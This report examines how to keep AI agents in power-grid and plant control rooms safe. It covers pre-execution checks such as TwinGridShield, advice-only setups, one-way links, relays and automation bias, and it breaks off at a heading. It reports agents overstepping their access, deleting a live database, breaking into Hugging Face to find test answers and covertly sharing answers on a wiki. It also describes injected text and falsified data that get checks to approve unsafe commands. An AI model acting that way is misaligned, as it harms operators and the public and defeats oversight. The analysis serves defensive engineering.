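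This rules out guarantees that something good will eventually happen. An operator might want a rule that every customer the agent disconnects eventually gets power back. However long the customers have waited, the agent could still reconnect them later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking a customer's money, but it can't make the seller deliver.

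A monitor can't enforce a deadline by halting the agent. "No district goes without power for more than 30 minutes" is a safety property, since the violation occurs at a definite moment, but if the monitor halts the agent during an outage, someone or something still has to close the breaker in time. Schneider concluded that not every safety property is enforceable, and gave real-time deadlines as the example.

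A monitor also can't enforce exact rules about secrecy. Whether an agent's commands reveal confidential information depends on what the agent would have done if the information had been different, so checking this requires comparing several runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this point to guardrails for AI agents, which check actions only within one run. An operator can sometimes use a stricter rule instead, such as forbidding the agent to send any outside message after it has read a confidential file, but this would also block harmless messages.

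The theorem still allows monitors to enforce most of the limits that engineers place on physical equipment. Schneider observed that safety-critical systems are mostly concerned with safety properties, and saw no obstacle to using such monitors in them. A monitor can also track earlier steps, so it could block an agent from opening one of two parallel lines while the other is out of service. Operators can also add checks one at a time, because monitors running together enforce all of their rules.

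A check on an agent's commands can stop the agent from causing an overflow at a pumping station, but it can't prevent every overflow, because the station keeps filling while the agent is halted. A check can also enforce a safety property without being useful, since one that blocks every command never lets the agent break a rule. The operator needs a fallback that can run the station when the check blocks a command.

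### Holding an action instead of refusing it

Schneider's monitors can only halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold back actions and insert them later. For example, if every payment must have a confirmation, the monitor can hold each payment until its confirmation arrives and then release both, so no payment takes effect without one.

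A check can prevent harm only if it happens before the action takes effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers gates that must immediately allow, block or replace each action of an AI agent. If such a gate must never interfere with an agent that follows the rules, it can enforce only safety properties, because it can't take back a payment that has gone through. Likewise, it can't undo the opening of a breaker.

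*Kairos* uses the waiting time to gather evidence. It blocks actions that its rules clearly forbid and releases those they clearly allow. If the rules don't settle a case, it holds the action while the agent keeps working on a private copy of the files. Before anything becomes irreversible, a language model or a person reviews what the agent did next and decides whether to release the action. In tests on ordinary computer tasks, Hempel and colleagues found that an agent under a strict version, which blocked every unclear action, completed only about half as many harmless tasks as an unprotected agent. Under the version that held unclear actions, the agent completed about as many as the unprotected one and was no easier to attack.

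Holding an agent's actions until they are checked is harder in a control room. An edit to a file can wait in a private copy, but the agent may need to know how the real grid responds to a switching command before it can choose its next step. A simulation could predict the response, but the prediction might be wrong. Delay can also do harm, for example if the command is to start a pump in a flood, so holding actions suits planned maintenance better than emergencies.

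### How TwinGridShield decides

Rafy's TwinGridShield (August 2026) applies these ideas to electricity. Rafy assumes that an attacker knows what commands exist and can write anything into the text the agent reads, but can't send commands directly to the equipment. TwinGridShield treats every well-formed command as a possible attack and calculates what it would do to the grid, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

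The agent can choose from only four types of command. It can change a generator's output, open a branch, disconnect a share of the demand at one node, or do nothing. Each command has a fixed format, and the software first checks that the named equipment exists and that the numbers fall within the permitted range.

The software then applies the command to a network twin, a model of the grid in its present state. It predicts the flows with a simplified method called DC power flow, which ignores voltage levels and losses. In this method, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, where a voltage angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage at that point. For a line k between nodes i and j,

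*flow on line k = bₖ × (θᵢ − θⱼ)*

where bₖ is a constant for the line and θ is the voltage angle. The power entering each node must also equal the power leaving it. Together these conditions form a set of linear equations that a computer can solve very quickly.

The software compares the result with its invariants. The network must stay in one piece, each branch must stay within its rating, and each generator must stay within its limits. The agent also can't disconnect more than a set amount of demand, with a separate limit for critical customers. If S is the set of all grid states that satisfy these invariants, x is the present state and a is the proposed command, the release rule is

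*release a only if a is well formed and the predicted next state f(x, a) is in S*

If the command fails the check, it isn't carried out on the grid. The software lists the invariants the command would have broken and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. It also adds the decision to a hash-chained log.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside S, under three assumptions:

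1. Every request to the equipment goes through the check.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the check releases.
3. The model predicts exactly those features of the next state that the invariants use.

By the first two assumptions, no command can bypass the check. The check releases a command only if the predicted next state is in S. By the third assumption, the real next state matches the prediction, so it is in S too.

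An operator can make the first two assumptions hold by controlling credentials and network connections. The third is harder because it depends on sensor readings, equipment records and an understanding of the physics, any of which can be wrong even if no one has attacked the check. The guarantee also does not cover whether a command serves a legitimate purpose, so the check will not stop an attacker who persuades the agent to make a pointless but harmless change.

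### Two parallel lines

An example with invented figures shows what the rule can do and where it fails. Two identical lines connect a power station to a town using 140 MW. Each line is rated for 100 MW and carries 35 MW for every degree of difference in voltage angle. With both lines in service, the difference is 2 degrees and each line carries 70 MW.

The agent proposes to open one of the lines. The remaining line would have to carry all 140 MW, so the twin predicts that the difference would rise to 4 degrees. Since 140 MW exceeds the line's 100 MW rating, the check refuses the command. Later that night, the town's demand falls to 90 MW and the agent tries again. The remaining line could carry that load within its rating, so the check allows the same command. A fixed list of forbidden commands couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

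But suppose the remaining line can really carry only 80 MW because a joint has worn out and nobody has updated the records. The check still compares 90 MW with the recorded 100 MW and releases the command, which overloads the line by 10 MW. The software followed its rule correctly, but the third assumption was false.

A wrong meter reading can have the same effect. If the town is using 105 MW when the meter shows 90, the released command overloads the remaining line even if the line's recorded rating is right. Engineers could reduce both dangers by having the check allow loads only up to 80% of each line's rating. It would then refuse the command at 90 MW, even when the line could carry 100 MW, which would be a false block.

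### TwinGridShield's results

Rafy's 14-node test grid is a standard model with 20 branches and five generators. The model has no suitable branch ratings, so Rafy assigned them, usually at 35% above each branch's normal flow. Rafy used a random command generator in place of a language model and set it to propose an unsafe command 84% of the time in the 500 trials that represented an attack and 6% of the time in 500 ordinary trials.

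With no check, 421 of the 500 attacked trials released an unsafe action. A check on command format made no difference because every command was well formed. A filter for suspicious phrases in the text reduced the number to 210, but it caught only the two styles of attack that contained those phrases and missed disguised instructions and altered operating procedures. TwinGridShield released no unsafe actions and blocked no safe ones.

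The figure of 421 doesn't measure how often attackers could manipulate a real agent, because it follows from the 84% that Rafy chose. The zero is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rafy used the same grid model to label actions as unsafe and to decide which ones to release, so a correctly written program had to score zero. The experiment does show that the program followed its rule, and did so quickly. Of the 461 unsafe commands it refused, 40 came from the ordinary trials, where there was no attack, so the same check covers both error and manipulation.

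Rafy then deliberately introduced errors into the model. In one set of trials, the true demand at each node differed from the reading by a random amount, up to a set limit. In another, every branch had a lower true rating than the model assumed. The table shows the share of truly unsafe actions that the check accepted.

| Size of the error | Demand readings wrong, up to this much either way | True ratings below the modelled ones by this much |
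|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings did more damage because all the errors were in the same direction. Random errors in demand partly cancel out, since one node may use more than its meter shows while its neighbour uses less. A utility's records could contain either kind of error. If an engineer copied the ratings from an old manual or calculated them for cooler weather, they may well all be too high.

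The accepted share of 30.09% is the most useful number in the study for an operator, because it shows that the quality of equipment records can matter more than the quality of the checking program. Rafy chose the ratings and picked the unsafe proposals from the most severe ones available, so the number isn't a forecast for a real grid. The tests also covered only one action at a time and left out voltage limits, cascading failures and multi-step attacks. Each check would take longer on a real grid, which has thousands of nodes, though control rooms routinely run similar calculations.

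Errors become more dangerous when an attacker chooses them, and a check adds little protection if it relies on the same false readings as the agent. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local distribution grid with many solar installations, using a fuller model that included voltage. The attacker falsified the solar data that both the agent and the check used. The check approved nearly all unsafe requests, even though it also ran standard tests for bad data. When Xia had the check compare its prediction with readings from a few customer meters that the attacker couldn't reach, it approved only a small share of the unsafe requests, but it also refused some safe ones close to the limit.

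Xia also had real language models, three versions of Anthropic's Claude, propose actions. The models often consulted the independent meters without being told to, but planting a note that this was unnecessary led some of them to approve unsafe requests. That supports keeping the decision outside the model. Another of Xia's experiments supports it less clearly. When the check itself was an optional tool, the agents nearly always used it, and making it compulsory didn't reduce the number of violations. Almost all the violations came from mistakes by the check. Making the check compulsory still protects an operator if an agent stops using it voluntarily.

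### Effects on task success

Checks can make an agent better at its job, though operators may expect them to make it safer but less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) reports one such case from the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests while another language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy, but its tools don't enforce it. If the agent tries to cancel a booking that the policy says it can't cancel, the tool cancels it and reports no error.

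These silent mistakes were common. In 78% of the failed runs, the agent left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting a problem. Reddy and colleagues therefore added four small programs, which they call gates. Before any change to the database, the gates read the current records and test the proposed change against the policy:

- One blocks cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken don't allow.
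- One blocks baggage changes that break the airline's rules on free bags.
- One blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- One blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

When a gate blocks a change, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. The gates don't use a language model or the benchmark's answers.

The agent, a small 2024 model called GPT-4o mini, attempted 50 tasks five times each. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts without the gates and 42.0% with them. A repetition with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent with the gates, as its estimated chance of completing a task in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

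The gains came mostly from the tasks where a gate had something to block. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could easily be chance. Blocking a forbidden change helps because the agent can still complete the task afterwards, whereas wrongly cancelling a booking usually ruins the task. Reddy and colleagues didn't test a gate that refuses without giving a reason, so part of the gain may come from the reason itself.

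Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task and found that the gates varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked something, and it produced nearly all of the improvement. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals. Both gates were deterministic and easy to read, so neither quality ensures that a rule is correct.

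The same gates also raised the success rate of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though this result is less certain because nobody has repeated it. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks with the gates. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, adding gates lowered success slightly, from 62.5% to 57.8%, mostly because of a programming error in a gate. In a second benchmark, where the tools usually report bad calls, the gates had nothing to block.

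This evidence comes from ordinary IT, and the positive result comes from a single kind of task. The result carries over best to equipment that accepts any well-formed command, like the earlier example of a substation controller that opens branch 7 regardless of load. A pump controller that already rejects dangerous speeds would gain little from another check of the same limit. The gates also let a change through if they crashed, which was reasonable in a benchmark but could be dangerous at a substation.

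Blocking an unsafe action doesn't ensure that the agent will find a safe way to finish the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which blocking nearly all unsafe actions still left very few tasks completed both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. In one of the airline tasks, the same check repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts. An airline customer can call back the next day, but a tank can keep filling while an agent repeats a refused command. The operator therefore has to decide how many refusals to allow before a person or a conventional controller takes over.

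## The case for confining agents to advice

In Rafy's tests, wrong line ratings led the check to accept up to 30% of the unsafe commands. An operator can avoid depending on such a check by giving the agent no way to send commands. The agent then reads plant data and recommends actions, and people decide which actions to take and carry them out themselves. Separate hardware protects the equipment if they make a mistake.

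The main argument for this arrangement is that an agent with no path to a breaker can't open it, even if it misreads the situation or follows an attacker's instructions. Nobody has to foresee the bad command, write a rule against it or notice it in time. The operator also keeps most of the current benefits of AI, since the uses that New York's utilities described were mainly forecasts, inspections and answers to customers. Engineers have worked with the protective hardware for decades, while checks designed for AI agents have seen little use outside the laboratory.

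At least one grid control room already uses AI this way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines. The operators decide which plan to use, if any. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), a study of chemical control rooms, reports preliminary evidence that operators had a lower workload and a better grasp of the plant when an AI system gave them recommendations.

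### The December 2025 principles

Official advice comes close to this position. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies, warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own and can produce plausible but false data. It therefore says LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies mean physical safety, so the warning covers decisions about how much pressure a gas main can take, but not about which invoice to pay.

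The agencies want the OT network to push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing connection into the plant. They also advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone in the control room notices. If the AI only makes recommendations, they can go through the plant's existing procedure for reviewing and recording changes.

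Any process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation, and the operator should set the thresholds for switching beforehand. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills needed for manual operation. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

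The principles are voluntary and rest on the agencies' judgement rather than on measurements of how often AI fails in OT. They are also less strict than confining agents to advice. The agencies say to "limit" active control rather than forbid it, and they discuss AI that updates control logic directly, with safety thresholds or other sensors that bring in a person.

### How a one-way link works

The strictest form of one-way transfer uses hardware called a data diode. A single optical fibre connects a computer inside the OT network, fitted with only a transmitter, to a computer outside it, fitted with only a receiver. Even an attacker who steals a password or plants an instruction can't send data back along the fibre, because there is no light source at the outer end.

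With most network software, the receiving computer confirms each packet of data and asks again for any that went missing, but it can't do this across a diode. A program on the inside computer therefore collects readings from the controllers, numbers them and sends them out with enough redundancy for the outside computer to repair small losses. The outside computer uses the numbers to spot gaps and builds a copy of the plant's database for the agent to read. In the earlier pump example, the agent could see that tank 2 was filling and recommend slowing pump 4, but it would have no way to send the command.

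A firewall can also restrict traffic, but it relies on software rules that an administrator can change and an attacker may be able to bypass, so it gives weaker assurance that the agent can't reach the plant.

The diode protects the plant from the agent but doesn't improve the agent's advice. A broken level sensor can still mislead the agent, and an attacker can still plant instructions in maintenance tickets and manuals, which usually come from the business network. The agent's commands can also reach the controller without using the fibre if an engineer uses a memory stick to carry in a settings file the agent wrote, or if the agent can use a vendor's remote maintenance connection.

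### How a protective relay works

When a person follows bad advice on the grid, the next safeguard is often a protective relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when its measurements indicate a fault. A current transformer around the line gives the relay a small current proportional to the large one. The relay compares this with a threshold, and the further the current exceeds the threshold, the sooner the relay acts. One standard type follows the rule

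*time to trip in seconds = T × 0.14 ÷ ((I ÷ Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)*

where I is the measured current, Iₛ is the threshold, and T is a setting that engineers choose so that the relay nearest the fault acts first. With T at 0.1, the relay trips after about 1 second at twice the threshold and after about 0.3 seconds at ten times the threshold. It sends current from a battery in the substation to the breaker's trip coil, so it works even if the substation has lost its power supply and its link to the control room. No person or network takes part, which is how the relay can satisfy the time condition when an operator can't.

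A relay protects equipment but doesn't guarantee supply. If an operator takes an agent's advice and opens the only line to a district, the district loses power, but the relay doesn't act because no current exceeds its threshold. Relays can also spread a disturbance. In the August 2003 blackout, a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line because the high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit, and an uncontrolled cascade followed.

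Many modern relays are small computers whose settings engineers can change over a network. An agent with access to those settings could raise the pickup current, Iₛ, so high that the relay no longer protected the line, and the operator might not notice until the next fault. The agent can safely read a relay's records through a one-way link, but changing a setting should require a person at the device, or at least a separate connection that the agent can't use.

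### How a safety instrumented system works

Process plants use safety instrumented systems for a similar purpose. Each has a sensor, a small controller called a logic solver, and a device that acts on the process, such as a valve. On the tank in the earlier example, the sensor could be a float switch near the top. When water lifts the float, the logic solver cuts power to the pump, even if the main controls are signaling it to run. Designers usually arrange the circuit so that a broken wire or a power failure also stops the pump. Where a needless shutdown would be expensive, they may fit three sensors and have the system act only when at least two detect a problem.

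These parts all have to be separate from the ones the main controls use. If both systems read the same level gauge and it sticks, neither detects the overflow. If they share a controller, a single crash or bad change disables both. Separate parts can still fail at the same time, especially if nobody tests them. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank gauge stuck during a delivery and the independent high-level switch didn't work either. Petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded.

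In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed it. The plant escaped harm because the intruders' software caused a fault, and the controllers responded by shutting the process down. An AI agent with a route to the same controllers could make the same kind of change, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. The key should stay in the locked position, and the agent's network should have no route to the safety controllers.

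Neither kind of hardware catches every bad recommendation, because one can cut off a district or take the wrong pump out of service while every measurement stays within limits. People have to catch the rest, so whether confining agents to advice works depends partly on how well people reject bad advice.

### Automation bias

People often accept what an automated system tells them even when other information contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the participants believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only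 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Other studies are less discouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who knew little about the task and had an incentive to hurry. Control-room operators are experts doing their own job, so they may do better than the average participant. However, the radiologists were also experts doing their own job, and even the most experienced of them got more than half the misleading cases wrong.

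A more reliable agent doesn't necessarily solve this. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices become complacent, and are more likely to when the automation is highly reliable. Even with unreliable automation, people detected fewer errors than when working manually. An agent that is right 999 times in 1,000 gives bad advice less often than one that is right 900 times in 1,000, but its operator gets much less practice at catching it.

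Operators' practice may matter most in an emergency. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and argue that overseeing them wears down the skills that oversight needs. Their evidence is mostly from office work, programming and earlier kinds of automation, but it fits the agencies' concern about manual skills and counts against any plan that keeps people in the control room only to approve an agent's actions.

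### How often people approve agents' requests

Recent data on approvals come from programming and office tasks, where the stakes are usually lower than in a control room. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. To test whether users refuse dangerous requests, a research vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

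Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an operator whose mistake could black out a town. The drop over a session is still a reason for concern about twelve-hour shifts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

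In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. Some were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. But about a third approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and the same share let the assistant read recent bank transactions. These participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

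Eight seconds is too little time to find out whether the line parallel to branch 7 is out for repair, though it may be enough to judge a calendar entry.

### How many approvals fit in an hour

Process industries already limit how often alarms interrupt an operator. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, explains that an operator has to notice an alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, act, and check whether the action worked. One alarm every ten minutes is probably acceptable, and two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives the same maximum of 12 an hour and attributes it to three alarm-management publications. Ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, in which operators are likely to miss important ones.

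An agent's request for approval takes much the same work as an alarm, so these limits allow a rough estimate. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each alarm or approval takes five minutes, the average that 12 an hour allows. For an approval, this includes reading the request, checking it against the plant's own readings, working out what could go wrong and watching the result.
- The operator is already handling six alarms an hour, the highest acceptable rate.
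- The operator has no other work.

The number of approvals that one operator can examine properly is then

*(60 − 6 × 5) ÷ 5 = 6 an hour*

The last assumption is generous because operators also make phone calls, fill in logs and talk to field crews, so the true number is probably lower. The number also depends on how complicated each request is. Hollifield estimates that an operator might diagnose only a few high-level alarms an hour on a tank with three inlets and three outlets, and a switching plan could be just as complicated. If each approval takes ten minutes, the answer falls to three. If each takes two minutes, it rises to 15, but the operator would face 21 interruptions an hour, well over the maximum of 12.

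The agent in the earlier example made 1,000 setpoint changes a day, or about 42 an hour. At six approvals an hour each, seven operators would have to be on duty around the clock to examine them all. At the pace of Yan's participants, one person could get through about 450 an hour, so a company might come to believe that one person was enough.

The estimate is for a quiet shift. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* mentions an incident at an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in 12 hours, about 12 a minute. Nobody could have examined an agent's requests properly during that shift. The control room therefore needs a rule to hold back the agent's requests once alarms pass a set rate, even though an operator might most want advice then.

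### The cost in speed

An operator who confines an agent to a few approved recommendations an hour gives up much of its speed. Some critics think human approval adds little in return. Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion piece about aerospace and defence companies, argues that people can't audit an agent working at machine speed, so their approval becomes a formality that causes delay. It recommends that they audit the agent's rules and reasoning instead, and give the agent more autonomy in stages as it earns trust.

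Supporters of confining agents to advice can reply that infrastructure already has fast automation. Relays clear faults in a second or less, and conventional controllers adjust pumps and generators continuously, all by rules that engineers have tested. The agent doesn't need to replace them. It can study last winter's demand and suggest better settings for a controller. An engineer then tests those settings on a simulator and installs them the following week, so one careful decision covers thousands of the controller's actions.

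This reply works well for maintenance, planning and tuning, but less well for tasks that need both speed and flexible judgement, such as rearranging a network after a storm has brought down a dozen lines at once. Conventional automation may have no rule for that situation, and an operator who has to check every step could take longer than an agent to restore power. A utility that keeps its agents out of such work accepts longer outages to avoid a rarer and perhaps larger failure. Nobody has yet measured that trade-off in a real control room.

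### Fewer and better-prepared approvals

If an operator can examine six requests an hour, the agent should make fewer than six, and each should cover a meaningful piece of work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike its style rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests they read plans more carefully. A control room could review a whole switching plan before a planned outage instead of 20 separate breaker operations.

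How a request presents its evidence also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests in office tasks. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from raw invoice rows. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four displays.

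| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

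Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this further gain. Reviewers with the best display still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also knew their task was to judge requests, and half the requests were unsafe. An operator who sees one bad recommendation a month would probably find it harder to stay alert.

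A well-prepared request for branch 7 would state that a crew has taken the parallel line out of service, so opening the branch now would cut power to the district. It would include the reading and the work order that support this.

That statement has to come from a source the agent doesn't control. Hossain and colleagues built theirs from a separate record of events, not the agent's own account. In a control room, a conventional power-flow program could produce the statement using data straight from the substations. The operator's usual screens should also keep receiving readings directly. If staff see the plant only through the agent's summary, an agent that has misread a sensor will mislead them too, and their approval will add no protection.

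Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, so that its suggestion influences them less. Managers could plant known errors in the agent's output and give anyone who misses one a break or more training. Staff could rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues drew these ideas from earlier research and didn't test them on agents in control rooms. Planted errors would be safer in a training simulator, because a control room operator who missed one might carry it out on live equipment.

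### When advice becomes action

An agent that starts out giving advice can end up in control without anyone deciding that it should. Operators find that the agent is usually right, then ask for a button that carries out its recommendations, and later for a setting that carries them out automatically. This is already common in programming. Anthropic found that 62% of its coding agent's users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about certain kinds of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105, and 31 involved requests that didn't tell the user what the command would do.

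The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. This shift from prevention to live monitoring makes sense for a programmer who can restore a file, but some switching errors would leave a control-room operator no time to interrupt.

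The one-way link is the best protection against this drift. A programmer can grant an agent more power with one click, but not across a fibre with no transmitter at the far end. Someone would have to propose, pay for and install a new connection, which the plant's change review should catch. It also helps if operators enter each command themselves on the ordinary control screen, where they see the current state of the equipment. They will sometimes make typing errors, and a tired operator can copy a bad recommendation as easily as click on it, so the relays and safety systems remain necessary.

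Refusal should also be the default, so that a recommendation lapses if nobody approves it within a time limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. A control room can use this tendency for protection by making approval take more effort than refusal. The time limit also reduces the chance that someone approves a switching plan after the network load has changed.

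The operator should rule out some actions in advance, such as changing a relay's threshold or bypassing a safety system on an agent's recommendation alone. Some of Yan's participants could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16, and when the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond its task. People who plan to decide case by case may be lenient when a case comes up.

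Refusal by default needs a fallback, just as a pre-execution check does. For example, a conventional level controller could start the standby pump if nobody responds to the agent's recommendation.

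## Whether harm is noticed in time to stop it

A relay responds to a measurement within seconds. Responding to a harmful action by an AI agent through monitoring usually takes longer, because a person has to notice the problem and act. Four incidents between December 2025 and July 2026 give some idea of how long this takes in ordinary IT systems. Two large blackouts, neither involving an AI agent, show how much time there is to respond on a power grid.

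### Four incidents

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine job on the company's test system when a credential failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. He publicly alerted Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data, within ten minutes, but the deletion was over before anyone could have read the command.

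On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of these customers. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. It had separate off-site backups, and the data was back by Sunday. Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Most of the delay therefore came before the restoration began. It can't have helped that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, as Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

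Railway has since changed its system so that deletions made this way become final only after 48 hours. This lengthens the time to harm from nine seconds to two days, so a ten-minute response would now be fast enough. An infrastructure operator could add the same delay to the deletion of a controller's saved settings, but not to a command to open a breaker that has to open immediately.

Less is public about the Amazon incident, and the two accounts disagree. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder. Amazon calls the interruption brief and blames user error. It says the fault affected only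 one service, a cost-tracking tool for customers, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

Neither account includes who noticed the fault or when, so the incident is weak evidence of how well monitoring works. Amazon says no customer inquired about the interruption. If so, it couldn't have learned of the problem from complaints.

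The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted days, which left much more time to intervene. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test and went looking for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into part of its production systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's automated detection flagged the intrusion by correlating unusual signals. The company announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials but couldn't undo the copying.

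Agents also spent weeks posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates their first posts to May 24. On June 2, a moderator noticed and cleaned up what looked like spam. From June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, many of them to share answers to timed research tasks. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

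Outside researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. OpenAI officials had already known about the posts for weeks, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The company acknowledged the incident on September 5, a day after the researchers published their findings, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

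It is unclear when OpenAI first knew about the posts. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI stopped its agents about four weeks after the first posts. The moderator had noticed the posts within nine days but couldn't switch off the agents.

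| Incident | Harmful action | First notice | Who noticed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | One deletion, nine seconds | Within ten minutes | The company's founder | About two days |
| AWS, December 2025 | Deleting and recreating an environment | Not public | Not public | 13 hours in one account, "brief" in Amazon's |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in and copying over three days | Within days | Hugging Face, before the agents' owner made the connection | Credentials replaced and machines rebuilt, but copied data stays copied |
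| DseWiki, May to July 2026 | More than 15,000 edits over about six weeks | After nine days, as spam | A moderator, then outside researchers in August | Moderator deleted pages |

### Alerts that didn't stop the agents

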